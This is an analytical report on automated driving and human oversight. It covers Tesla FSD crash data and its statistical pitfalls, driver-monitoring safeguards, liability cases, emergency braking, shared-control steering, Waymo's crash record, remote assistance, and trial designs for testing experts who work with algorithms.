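In June NHTSA opened an inquiry after a Tesla in Texas hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that an automated driving system had been on (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). In July federal investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden FSD in a fatal crash (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026). An override alone does not show that the driver meant to take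 control, because drivers seem to have cancelled the steering by accident in 111 Autopilot crashes.

That autumn, journalists linked a series of fatal crashes to Tesla's filings. Carmakers must tell NHTSA about a fatal crash if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact, but Tesla redacts much of what it submits. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026), the journalist Fred Lambert began matching the filings to news and police reports.

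One of the crashes happened in New Jersey on 22 August 2026. A Tesla crossed the grass median, hit a tree and struck an oncoming car, killing its driver, Phillip Eastman. The police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Tesla's filing listed its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged", according to Lambert's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026). Lambert's *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother* (2026) and *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (2026) describe Teslas that left the road in Alabama and Missouri.

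In two other fatal crashes, the Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three cases in November.

These filings show that a police report may miss the involvement of partial automation, so studies that rely on police reports to identify it will undercount such crashes. The filings do not prove that the software caused the crashes. A system that was on 20 seconds before impact may have had nothing to do with the crash, and the published versions omit what the driver and the car did.

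### Tesla's safety figures and their comparison group

Without the number of miles driven, a list of crashes cannot show whether a system is dangerous. TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter* reports the figures Tesla publishes for miles driven per major collision.

| Who is driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Teslas using FSD, with a supervising driver | 5.1 million |
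| Teslas driven manually with active safety features | 2.3 million |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 699,000 |

The February 2026 update showed a similar rate, with 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

FSD appears about seven times as safe as the US average, but manually driven Teslas with active safety features already appear 3.3 times as safe. Compared with those cars, FSD appears only 2.2 times as safe, so more than half of the sevenfold advantage (on a logarithmic scale) is not due to FSD.

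Part of Tesla's apparent safety advantage comes from counting different kinds of crashes. For its own cars, Tesla counts crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar device. For the national average, it uses crashes after which at least one vehicle was towed away, which are more common. Reuters calculates that this mismatch roughly tripled the figure in an earlier claim that Teslas using driver assistance were ten times as safe. Teslas are also 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for all American vehicles, and newer cars of every make have better safety features. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the company's report "marketing puffery" in his critique, *New Tesla FSD safety data*.

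Tesla defends the tow-away data as the closest match to its own measure of severity, and considers the comparison with manually driven Teslas the most valid. That comparison is better, since the cars are similar and report crashes in the same way. Tesla's submission to European regulators, *Article 39*, also separates the results by type of road. On each type, cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

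Drivers' choice of when to use FSD could still skew the comparison. Suppose there are 2 major collisions per 10 million miles in easy conditions and 10 in hard ones, whether FSD is on or not. If 5% of FSD miles and 40% of manual miles are hard, the rate is 2.4 per 10 million miles with FSD and 5.2 without it. FSD would appear more than twice as safe even though it prevented no collisions. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether drivers are this selective, but the company acknowledges that its data do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation.

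Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. If a driver takes over from a car in trouble and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla does not count the crash against FSD. NHTSA's reporting rule uses a 30-second window, but the agency does not require carmakers to report their mileage, so it cannot calculate its own crash rate. In a June 2026 letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), two senators asked NHTSA to collect data on mileage and road conditions and to explain why it accepts Tesla's redactions.

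Even a perfect version of this comparison would measure a driver and FSD together against a driver alone. It could show that FSD helps a driver, but not that the car can drive safely without supervision.

### Safeguards

Carmakers have several ways to keep drivers engaged, and the evidence for most of them concerns drivers' behaviour rather than crashes.

The oldest way to monitor drivers is with a sensor that detects force on the steering wheel. The sensor is cheap, and drivers can act sooner if their hands are already on the wheel. But the drivers in the Autopilot crashes NHTSA examined had satisfied the checks Tesla used at the time, and the drivers on Volvo's test track had their hands on the wheel when they hit the obstacle. The sensor can also give false alarms when a driver's hand rests too lightly on the wheel to be detected.

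Cameras that follow the driver's eyes and head can detect someone looking at a phone, which a wheel sensor cannot. But they can't detect whether a driver looking at a stationary car understands that it is a danger. Super Cruise uses such a camera and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Cicchino cites a field study in which hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions. Like the crash comparison, this finding does not isolate the camera's effect.

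If the driver looks away or lets go, most systems issue alerts that become more insistent. Tesla's final alert is an order to take over immediately, after which the car slows to a stop. Alerts change how drivers behave. On the test track they kept drivers' eyes on the road, and in a 2024 IIHS study of 14 people using Autopilot, strong warnings became rarer after the first week. But the drivers in that study also learned how long they had between reminders and timed their distractions to fit. Stopping is also dangerous if the car is in a live lane. Tesla redacted the reasons the two Teslas were stationary, so the public can't tell whether unresponsive drivers played a part.

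Tesla cites the rarity of its driver-monitoring warnings as evidence that drivers pay attention. Of 513 million lane changes made with FSD, only 2.5% came within seven seconds after a warning. This would be reassuring if the monitor caught nearly all inattention, but a monitor that missed most of it would also give few warnings. To find out how much it misses, someone independent would have to film drivers and check the monitor against the recordings. Tesla has also asked European regulators to let FSD start manoeuvres, such as lane changes, even while it is warning an inattentive driver.

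A lockout disables the system for a driver who repeatedly ignores alerts. Tesla introduced one as part of the 2023 recall. Lockouts give drivers a reason to respond to alerts and keep the worst offenders from using the system, at least for a while. No study has yet isolated the effect of lockouts on crashes.

Limits on where the system works do not depend on the driver's attention. Super Cruise operates only on roads that General Motors has mapped and approved. Drivers could use Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, and in July 2023 one using it hit a lorry turning across a rural highway in Virginia, in a fatal crash. Limiting Autopilot to motorways would have prevented that use, but the 2023 recall instead added warnings on roads with junctions. Such limits can't help with a fire engine parked on a motorway, so a carmaker still needs to monitor the driver there.

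In 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems on these and similar features. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one, from Lexus, acceptable. The ratings reflect expert judgment about good design, because nobody has shown that cars with higher ratings crash less.

Designers can also encourage drivers to share the steering. NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted a driver's attempt to steer and then switched its automated steering off. Competing systems paused while the driver steered and resumed afterwards, so drivers could help without taking over completely. The pausing design seems a promising answer to Bainbridge's problem, because it gives drivers practice and something to do.

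### Who is liable when supervision fails

Under American law, the driver of a Level 2 car is usually responsible for supervising it, but a jury can also find the manufacturer at fault. In 2019 a Florida driver using Autopilot dropped a phone and reached for it. The car ran through an intersection and struck a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla.

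The jury set compensation at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for 33% of it, about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the company's total to $243 million. Reports of a $329 million verdict include the driver's share. Tesla argued that the driver was to blame, and it has appealed. The company has won other trials over Autopilot crashes and settled several cases without disclosing the terms.

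What a company tells drivers can affect its liability. Tesla's small print requires active supervision, and Reuters notes that the company often relies on such warnings in court. But its chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla was close to allowing drivers to text while driving. NHTSA believes the name "Autopilot" encourages drivers to trust the system too much, and a California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was deceptive.

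So far, prosecutors have held the person in the driver's seat criminally responsible. After a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light near Los Angeles in 2019 and killed two people, its driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation. In Arizona, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018 while its paid safety operator was looking at a phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators had faulted the operator for not watching the road and Uber for failing to guard against operators' complacency.

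The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The description fits best where the company knew that people supervise badly and did little about it, and less well where a driver deliberately got around a good driver-monitoring system. Courts need the car's data to tell these cases apart, which is another reason to object to the redactions.

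Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a driver's legal responsibility depends on how much supervision the car needs. If the government authorises a car as able to drive itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives while the system is on, though they must respond to a request to take over. A car that needs constant supervision cannot be authorised, and the Act makes it an offence to market one in a way that could make people think it drives itself.

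## Letting the car intervene, share control or drive alone

A driver who supervises a car has little to do until something goes wrong. Carmakers can avoid giving drivers that role by leaving the driving to them and letting the car intervene only when a crash is near. They can also have the driver and the car steer at the same time, or build a car that needs no supervision.

### Automatic emergency braking

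An emergency braking system uses cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to detect when the car is getting too close to something ahead. Mueller explains in *Advanced driver assistance* that most systems first warn the driver and prepare the brakes to work at full strength. If the driver does not respond, the car brakes by itself.

Mueller, a research scientist at IIHS, cites a study in which cars that only warned the driver had 27% fewer rear-end crashes than cars without the technology, while cars that also braked by themselves had about 50% fewer. Nearly half of the larger reduction came from letting the car act without the driver. A warning is advice that the driver must notice and act on in time.

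The largest study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government. It matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often and had 55% fewer rear-end crashes that caused moderate or worse injuries. The reduction in rear-end crashes of any severity grew from 44% to 53% as the technology improved.

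PARTS did not know how far each car had driven, so its main method compares crashes that a feature could prevent with crashes that it could not, such as those in which another driver hits the car from behind. Suppose cars without emergency braking hit other vehicles from behind as often as they are hit from behind, and cars with it do so half as often as they are hit. PARTS would then estimate that the feature halves these crashes. This estimate could still be too high if careful drivers are more likely to buy cars with the feature, because they hit others less often but can do little about being hit.

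The study also counted cars that had the feature, whether or not it was on. This probably makes the estimate only slightly too low, since 93% of the cars researchers checked at dealerships in 2023 had emergency braking switched on.

The evidence is weaker for people outside vehicles. PARTS found 8.5% fewer crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and people on small devices, while an IIHS study that Mueller cites found 27% fewer crashes with pedestrians. The difference may be partly because PARTS included cyclists, whom only some systems recognise. Many systems also struggle to detect pedestrians on unlit roads, although newer ones do better.

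PARTS's figures also allow a rough comparison between brief and continuous help with steering. Cars that warned drifting drivers and nudged them back into the lane had 5.3% fewer crashes in which a single vehicle left the road, while cars that could also steer continuously to stay centered in the lane had 4.4% fewer. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reductions were 9.2% and 10.6%. Continuous steering thus brought no clear extra benefit, which fits the crash records of BMWs and Nissans with partial automation.

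Emergency braking can help even when it fails to prevent a crash. In two IIHS demonstrations, a car hit a stationary one, first at 25 mph (40 km/h) and then at 12 mph, the speed its automatic braking would have slowed it to. The first crash caused about $28,000 in damage and the second $5,700.

Drivers also have little opportunity to rely on the system. *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, by de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), gives the example of a system that brakes when a collision is 0.8 seconds away. At 50 km/h, that is 11 metres from a stationary car. Few people would keep their foot on the accelerator and trust the car to stop that late, so the driver's job stays much the same. Braking late also limits false alarms. A system that braked two seconds earlier could prevent more crashes, but it would often brake for a danger the driver was about to avoid.

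In 2024 NHTSA required emergency braking on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2029. The agency now wants to extend the deadline to 2031. Carmakers have already made the technology standard on at least 95% of these vehicles under a voluntary agreement, but the rule requires the systems to do more, including brake for pedestrians in the dark.

### Guardian systems

A "guardian" system extends the principle of emergency braking to steering and speed. The driver does all the driving, and the car changes the driver's input only as much as safety requires. If u(human) is the driver's input, the car applies

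u = the safe input closest to u(human).

For example, a driver might begin to turn the front wheels 10° to the left without noticing a cyclist there. If the software predicts that any turn sharper than 4° will lead to a collision, it turns the wheels only 4°. If the driver had chosen 3°, the software would have changed nothing.

It is difficult to work out which inputs are safe, because an input that causes no immediate collision may still put the car in a position from which no steering or braking can prevent one. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) describes a program that predicts where each of a large number of possible inputs would take the vehicle over the next moments. It rejects those that lead to danger and picks the remaining input nearest to the person's own. For a simulated race car, the program could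 compare more than 10,000 paths at a time, 60 times a second.

Twenty people tried the method on the race car and a simulated balancing robot. They could do whatever they liked as long as they tried to avoid unsafe areas. The program made them safer even though it had no information about where they wanted to go, and they reported little frustration.

A guardian has an important advantage over partial automation when its sensors miss something, such as a lorry, because the driver is still driving and will probably see it. A false detection is more worrying, because it could make the car override a driver who was right.

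The simulated tests had no traffic, and guardian systems that control both steering and speed have no crash record comparable to that of emergency braking. Drivers might also take more risks if they knew the car would correct them. De Winter and colleagues mention that ships began to travel faster through busy waters once they had radar, which offset some of radar's safety benefit.

### Steering together

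In shared control, the driver and the car steer continuously at the same time. The usual method is force feedback, known as haptic shared control. A motor applies a gentle force to the steering wheel so the driver can feel which way the car is steering. The driver can follow the force or push against it without switching the system off.

A simple rule describes how the two inputs combine:

u = αu(machine) + (1 − α)u(human)

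Here u is the steering angle that the car applies, and α is the machine's share of control. At α = 0 the person drives unaided, and at α = 1 the machine drives alone. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) describes the same rule for cars, except that its weight measures the human's share.

Suppose a box is in the middle of the lane, and the car must turn at least 5° in either direction to miss it. The driver steers 8° to the left. The table shows what happens if the machine steers 6° to the left and if it steers 8° to the right.

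| Machine's share (α) | Machine steers 6° left | Machine steers 8° right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8° left, misses the box | 8° left, misses the box |
| 0.25 | 7.5° left, misses | 4° left, hits |
| 0.5 | 7° left, misses | Straight ahead, hits |
| 0.75 | 6.5° left, misses | 4° right, hits |
| 1 | 6° left, misses | 8° right, misses |

When the driver and the machine both steer left, blending works well and can average out small errors, as it did with the judges' risk estimates. When they choose opposite sides, every value of α between about 0.19 and 0.81 leads to a collision, although each would have missed the box alone. Safety therefore does not always change gradually as α moves towards 1 (full automation), and a designer who knows that α = 1 is safe cannot assume that α = 0.75 is nearly as safe.

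Force feedback reduces this danger because the driver feels the steering wheel pull to the right and, if there is time, can give way or push harder. Wang and colleagues also describe indirect systems, in which a computer combines the driver's steering with its own and turns the wheels electronically. In such a car, the driver might turn the steering wheel for an 8° swerve, get 4°, and not feel why.

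Engineers can also vary α from moment to moment. Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, set it to

α = 1 − P(machine failure)

so a machine with a 10% chance of failing gets 90% of the control. They tested this on a robot arm that had to put a peg in a hole whose exact position the machine did not know. The operator's controls pushed back harder when the machine was more confident, so the operator could feel how far to trust it. Together they could cope with position errors more than five times as large as the robot could alone.

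The formula is less suitable for a car. It ignores the chance that the human will fail, although a drowsy driver may be worse than a machine with a high estimated probability of failure. It also works only if that estimate is accurate. Software that has not detected a lorry will calculate a low probability and keep most of the control.

### Sharing or alternating

Most partly automated cars alternate control instead of sharing it. The car steers until the driver takes over, and then the driver steers alone. For about ten years, Abbink and de Winter debated in front of their students at Delft University of Technology whether alternating or sharing control is better. De Winter and colleagues published the debate with a response from Petermeijer.

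Abbink argues that alternating control causes the problems Bainbridge described, because drivers stop doing the task and then suddenly have to respond. With shared control, drivers never stop steering, so they keep using their skills and can easily feel when the car makes a mistake. He cites a 2008 simulator study in which the automation failed without warning just before a bend. The drivers who shared control stayed in their lane, but all those who had let the car steer went off the road. Abbink accepts alternating control once a carmaker takes responsibility for what the car does.

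De Winter replies that shared control gives drivers little help and has many of the same problems. In one experiment on a narrow road, drivers were on average 7.4 cm from the middle of the lane with shared steering and 8.7 cm without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which suggests that they relied on the system and gave up some of its safety benefit. Physical guidance can also make it harder for people to learn a movement, so drivers might lose skill even though they never let go of the wheel. The forces on the steering wheel are sometimes too faint to feel, which makes it hard to tell whether the system is on. When they are strong, drivers may find them annoying and switch the system off.

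De Winter also estimates how many collisions would result from 1,000 emergencies that require a swerve. He uses results from a simulator and assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of cases and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. He estimates 10 collisions if the car steers alone, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Shared control does worse because drivers resist or delay swerves that would have prevented a collision.

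These numbers are a good argument for letting the car act alone in a real emergency, but they don't include swerves made when there is no emergency. Say a car meets one such emergency every 100,000 km and swerves by mistake once every million km. For every 1,000 emergencies there would be 100 mistaken swerves. If half of those caused a collision, the car steering alone would have 60 collisions in total instead of 10. A driver with a hand on the wheel could stop some of the mistaken swerves, so which arrangement is safer depends on how often they happen.

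Petermeijer hypothesizes that the choice between alternating and shared control depends on how complex the surroundings are and how much warning the driver gets. He thinks alternating control suits simple roads where the car can ask for help well in advance or stop safely by itself, while shared control suits moderately complex roads where the car may fail without warning. He doubts one of Abbink's main claims, because there is little evidence that a driver whose hands are busy is also paying attention. Some drivers on Volvo's test track hit an obstacle while holding the wheel, which also gives some reason for doubt.

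A newer experiment supports Abbink on reaction times. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people overtake traffic in a simulator at a fixed 50 km/h. In each automated drive, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist. Drivers reacted faster with shared control than with alternating control, needed less force, and kept a larger margin before a possible collision.

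However, the experiment does not show which approach would work better in the cars that carmakers would build. Both systems were deliberately simple, and the alternating version gave no warnings. The researchers also detected drivers' reactions differently for each system, which may explain part of the difference in reaction speed. The participants knew that the car might fail, and it did in every automated drive, so they had little chance to become complacent.

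People who reacted more slowly tended to report more control over the car, the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected. The study had so few participants that the pattern may not hold up, but it is a reason to evaluate such systems by measuring what drivers do as well as asking them how they feel.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless operation removes the need for anyone in the car to stay alert. The best independent evidence on its safety is a July 2026 study, described in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), that compared about 50 million driverless miles in four cities with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

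The main difficulty was that companies had to report far more crashes than ordinary drivers do. During the study period, 2021 to 2024, they had to report even a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park, whereas about half of all crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police. The researchers first removed hundreds of duplicate reports, then incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. This left 736 crashes involving Waymo and other companies.

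The researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. A crash that inflated an airbag counted, for example, but one in which a person complained of pain and then left did not. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard. They included 89 involving Waymo cars, 64 of them in driverless operation. That is about 1.3 per million miles, compared with about 4 for human drivers.

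The result depends on those judgments. If the researchers had counted twice as many of Waymo's driverless crashes, the reduction would have been 36% instead of 68%. But they may have been too strict with Waymo, because many human drivers don't report crashes that a reasonable person would.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second result is reassuring, because a cautious car that brakes unexpectedly might have been hit from behind more often.

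Waymo's own published figures cover a much longer distance, 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 58. The table compares Waymo's figures for crashes causing any injury to the IIHS results for all police-reportable crashes.

| City | IIHS, police-reportable crashes | Waymo's own figures, crashes with any injury |
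|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |
| Atlanta | Not included | −87% |
| All | −68% | −82% |

The two sources' overall figures for injury crashes are close, at 81% and 82%. The large gap for San Francisco may be partly because the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property. Waymo also adjusts its human comparison to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which matters if those streets are unusually dangerous. IIHS had data on few miles in Austin, so its result there is weak evidence.

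Waymo's figure for all injuries also includes an adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The company lists the crash reports it uses so that others can check its work, but the mileage in both analyses comes from Waymo. Its competitors do not publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

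Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. Americans die in crashes at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, which amounts to only three or four deaths in 271 million miles. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's data cover only urban roads the company had mapped in advance, so they do not show how its cars would perform elsewhere.

The comparison also uses an average across all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or in old cars without emergency braking. It does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than an attentive driver in a new car. China's standard specifies an attentive driver, though not a new car. The average is the right benchmark for a city that wants to reduce crashes, because robotaxis replace trips by all sorts of drivers. A careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi needs a different comparison, which nobody has yet made well.

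### Errors that crash rates miss

A car can drive dangerously many times before anyone gets hurt. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo's cars for driving past stopped school buses, and in December the company recalled about 3,000 cars to correct their software. The school district in Austin had reported further violations after an earlier correction. A comparison of crash rates would leave out any of these incidents in which the car didn't hit something.

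The case also shows that a fault in shared software can affect every car in a fleet, whereas one driver who ignores school buses endangers only the children on one route. But a good correction reaches every car at once, which isn't possible with human drivers.

Level 4 requires a car to bring itself to a safe stop, which can be difficult. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Then, because it had misclassified the collision, it tried to pull over to a safe stop and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), which made her injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging, and General Motors later closed the service.

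### What remote staff do

Driverless cars still get help from people. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information or advice, from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance. Waymo says its staff provide remote assistance. For example, if the software cannot determine whether a road is closed, the car can send staff camera images and a question. A worker answers or suggests a route, and the software continues to drive and can reject the suggestion.

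A car that asks a remote worker for help is still Level 4 under SAE's classification if it can wait or stop safely when nobody answers, because it does not need the worker to avoid a crash. If it needed the worker to brake within two seconds, the worker would be supervising it remotely, with all the problems of supervision plus a delay in the connection.

Waymo's service falls slightly short of the stricter definition of full automation, in which no expert decides any case. The driving is automated, but the car defers some decisions about how to continue a trip to remote staff, such as whether it may pass an obstacle. Waymo's crash record therefore reflects the performance of its cars and remote staff together, and it might change if the staff were removed.

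Remote staff can also receive more requests than they can handle promptly. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that some cars waited in the road and blocked traffic. The wait for a review grows with the queue, as it does in a hospital with too few radiologists, and a citywide failure can add requests from the whole fleet at once.

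### Tesla's Cybercab

Passengers in Tesla's Cybercab cannot take over driving in the usual way because the car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a small number of Cybercabs began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026.

Removing the Cybercab's controls fixes the passenger's share in the blending rule at zero. This prevents mistaken or half-hearted takeovers, which have contributed to crashes in partly automated cars. It also means that if the software drives poorly in heavy rain, Tesla can keep the car off the road in such weather but cannot ask the passenger to drive.

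American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and Tesla did so for the Cybercab. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification on the day the service began. It is examining Tesla's data and reasoning, including how much Tesla relied on its decision that some standards do not apply to a car like this. The audit concerns compliance, and NHTSA has not found that the car is unsafe.

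A second inquiry concerns how Tesla's robotaxis drive. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition, submitted with links to three videos, alleging that the Cybercab and driverless versions of the Model Y break the speed limit near schools. The agency lists four reported incidents, with no crashes or injuries, and on 9 October it began deciding whether to grant the petition.

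Neither inquiry provides a crash rate, and no other published figure can substitute for one. Teoh and colleagues limit their findings to the vehicles they studied, and Tesla's statistics for FSD cover cars with a supervising driver. Tesla's robotaxis use different sensors and software from Waymo's, so their safety has to be judged from their own crash record.

The speeding allegation raises a problem that better sensors would not solve, because a car that never gets tired or distracted can still be dangerous if its maker sets it to drive too fast. Mueller warns that the benefits of driverless cars will depend on whether companies design them to avoid crashes or to please customers, for instance by letting the cars exceed the speed limit.

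## Testing the expert and algorithm together and monitoring them in use

A crash record or trial result describes one combination of people, software and conditions, so a hospital or court that copies an arrangement from elsewhere has to test it again on its own cases. It also has to keep checking afterwards, because experts work differently as they get used to an algorithm.

### The three-way test

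The test compares the expert alone, the algorithm alone, and the expert with the algorithm, on the same kinds of cases.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Expert with algorithm, against expert alone | Does the algorithm help the expert? |
| Expert with algorithm, against algorithm alone | Does the expert improve on the algorithm? |
| Algorithm alone, against expert alone | Which should decide if only one of them can? |

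Before the test starts, the organisation should write down which cases the test covers, which outcome counts, when to measure it, and how much worse one kind of error is than another. It should also state the smallest benefit that would justify the cost. If the aim is to save work, it should instead state how much worse an outcome it would accept, as the researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial did for interval cancers. Otherwise, it can pick whichever measure looks best once the results are in.

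The algorithm runs on every case, but the experts see its output in only a random subset. The other cases show how the experts do alone. The stored output shows what the algorithm would have decided in every case, so researchers can evaluate it without letting it decide real cases. This method is limited when outcomes can be observed only after some decisions, a problem called selective labels. Because of this problem, researchers in the Wisconsin court experiment could estimate only a range for how well the algorithm would do alone.

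Developers often report just the algorithm's own accuracy, which doesn't predict the accuracy of the people who use it. For a yes-or-no decision, let a be the share of cases in which the algorithm is right, f the share of its right answers that the expert follows, and w the share of its wrong answers that the expert follows. Then

accuracy together = a × f + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

The table applies this to two invented programs.

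| | Algorithm alone (a) | Right answers followed (f) | Wrong answers followed (w) | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 90% | 95% | 50% | 90.5% |
| Second program | 94% | 93% | 90% | 88.0% |

The second program is more accurate than the first, but its users are less accurate than the first program's users because they hardly ever catch its mistakes. Perhaps it gives only a verdict, while the first program marks its findings on the image. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that when a trial finds no benefit, the advice may still have been useful but presented to the experts in an unhelpful form.

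### Randomising cases, experts or sites

Randomising cases is the easiest option. For example, a hospital can show the algorithm's output only for patients with even record numbers. Each expert then works both with and without the algorithm, so differences in skill between experts have little effect on the comparison. But whatever experts learn from the advice, good or bad, also affects their decisions in the cases without it.

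Randomising experts avoids this, because each expert either always or never sees the output. But if one group happens to include two excellent radiologists, it will look better regardless of the software, so the test needs many more experts.

Sometimes one group affects the other, for example when colleagues discuss the software, or when an algorithm recommends intensive care so often that no beds remain for the other group's patients. The organisation then has to randomise whole sites, and it needs enough of them that one unusual site can't determine the result.

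### How repeated exposure changes the result

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated use. They separate these effects by what experts have been used to and what is in front of them now. In the following invented example, the physicians' accuracy would otherwise have stayed the same over the six months.

| Physicians' history | Advice on this case | Correct decisions |
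|---|---|---|
| Never had advice | No | 80% |
| Never had advice | Yes, for the first time | 86% |
| Six months with advice | Yes | 83% |
| Six months with advice | No | 76% |

The immediate effect of the advice is a gain of 6 percentage points (86 − 80). The habituation effect is a loss of 3 points (83 − 86) as physicians get used to the advice. The global effect is the sum of these two, a gain of 3 points over never having had the advice. The skilling effect is a loss of 4 points (76 − 80), which means physicians who lose the advice after six months do worse than if they had never had it.

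If the hospital tested the software after six months by switching it off for a few cases, it would compare 83% with 76% and conclude that the software adds 7 points. But physicians using the software are only 3 points better than they were before it arrived.

The immediate and habituation effects also suggest what to change. If advice does harm at first but helps later, physicians need realistic practice before they use it with patients, or the software needs a clearer display. If advice helps at first but the benefit shrinks, physicians may be following it too readily or starting to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. They also suggest refresher training, or showing advice only where it is most likely to help.

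Randomising which cases come with advice can produce a wrong estimate of the advice's long-run benefit, even if nobody loses any skill. Suppose a program is right 90% of the time, and physicians who always see its advice gradually come to agree with it 20 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Each extra point of agreement adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points of accuracy, so accuracy eventually rises by 16 points. In a trial that shows the advice in half of the cases, agreement grows by only 10 points, which raises accuracy by 8. The trial would understate the long-run benefit by 8 points. If physicians instead grew tired of false alarms and began to ignore a good program, the trial would overstate the benefit.

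Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four effects. Some experts always have the advice and some never do, while others start or stop at staggered dates. At each date, the researchers can compare experts who are new to the advice with those who are used to it, and experts who have just lost it with those who never had it.

In simulations where experts came to rely more on the algorithm over time, the design needed at least about 175 experts to estimate the overall benefit more accurately than randomising cases did if past exposure had a strong effect, and nearly 3,700 if the effect was weak. Few hospitals have that many radiologists, so several would have to run such a trial together. The design also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial, which is often untrue of systems based on large language models.

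### Deferral when experts change

An expert's accuracy also changes over hours and days, which affects when an algorithm should defer to the expert. Suppose an algorithm is right 85% of the time, and a radiologist is right 92% of the time in the morning and 80% in the afternoon. A deferral system that has learned only the radiologist's average of 86% would send every case to the radiologist. A system that switched to the algorithm in the afternoon would be right in 88.5% of cases.

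An expert's accuracy can vary widely within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They built a deferral system that also factors in the time and whether the expert's recent answers were right. On chest X-rays, the chance that the system ranked an image with a given finding above one without it rose from about 79% to 84%.

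A version that used only the time did just as well, because the simulated radiologist followed the same daily pattern in training and testing. In a separate test on everyday photographs, the record of recent answers was more useful when the expert did not follow the usual pattern.

The evidence for these gains is still limited. Mou and colleagues based their simulated radiologist on a study of fatigue and exaggerated the swings in performance to make differences between the systems visible. They also used the recorded answers of three real people who had labelled everyday photographs. In that test, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

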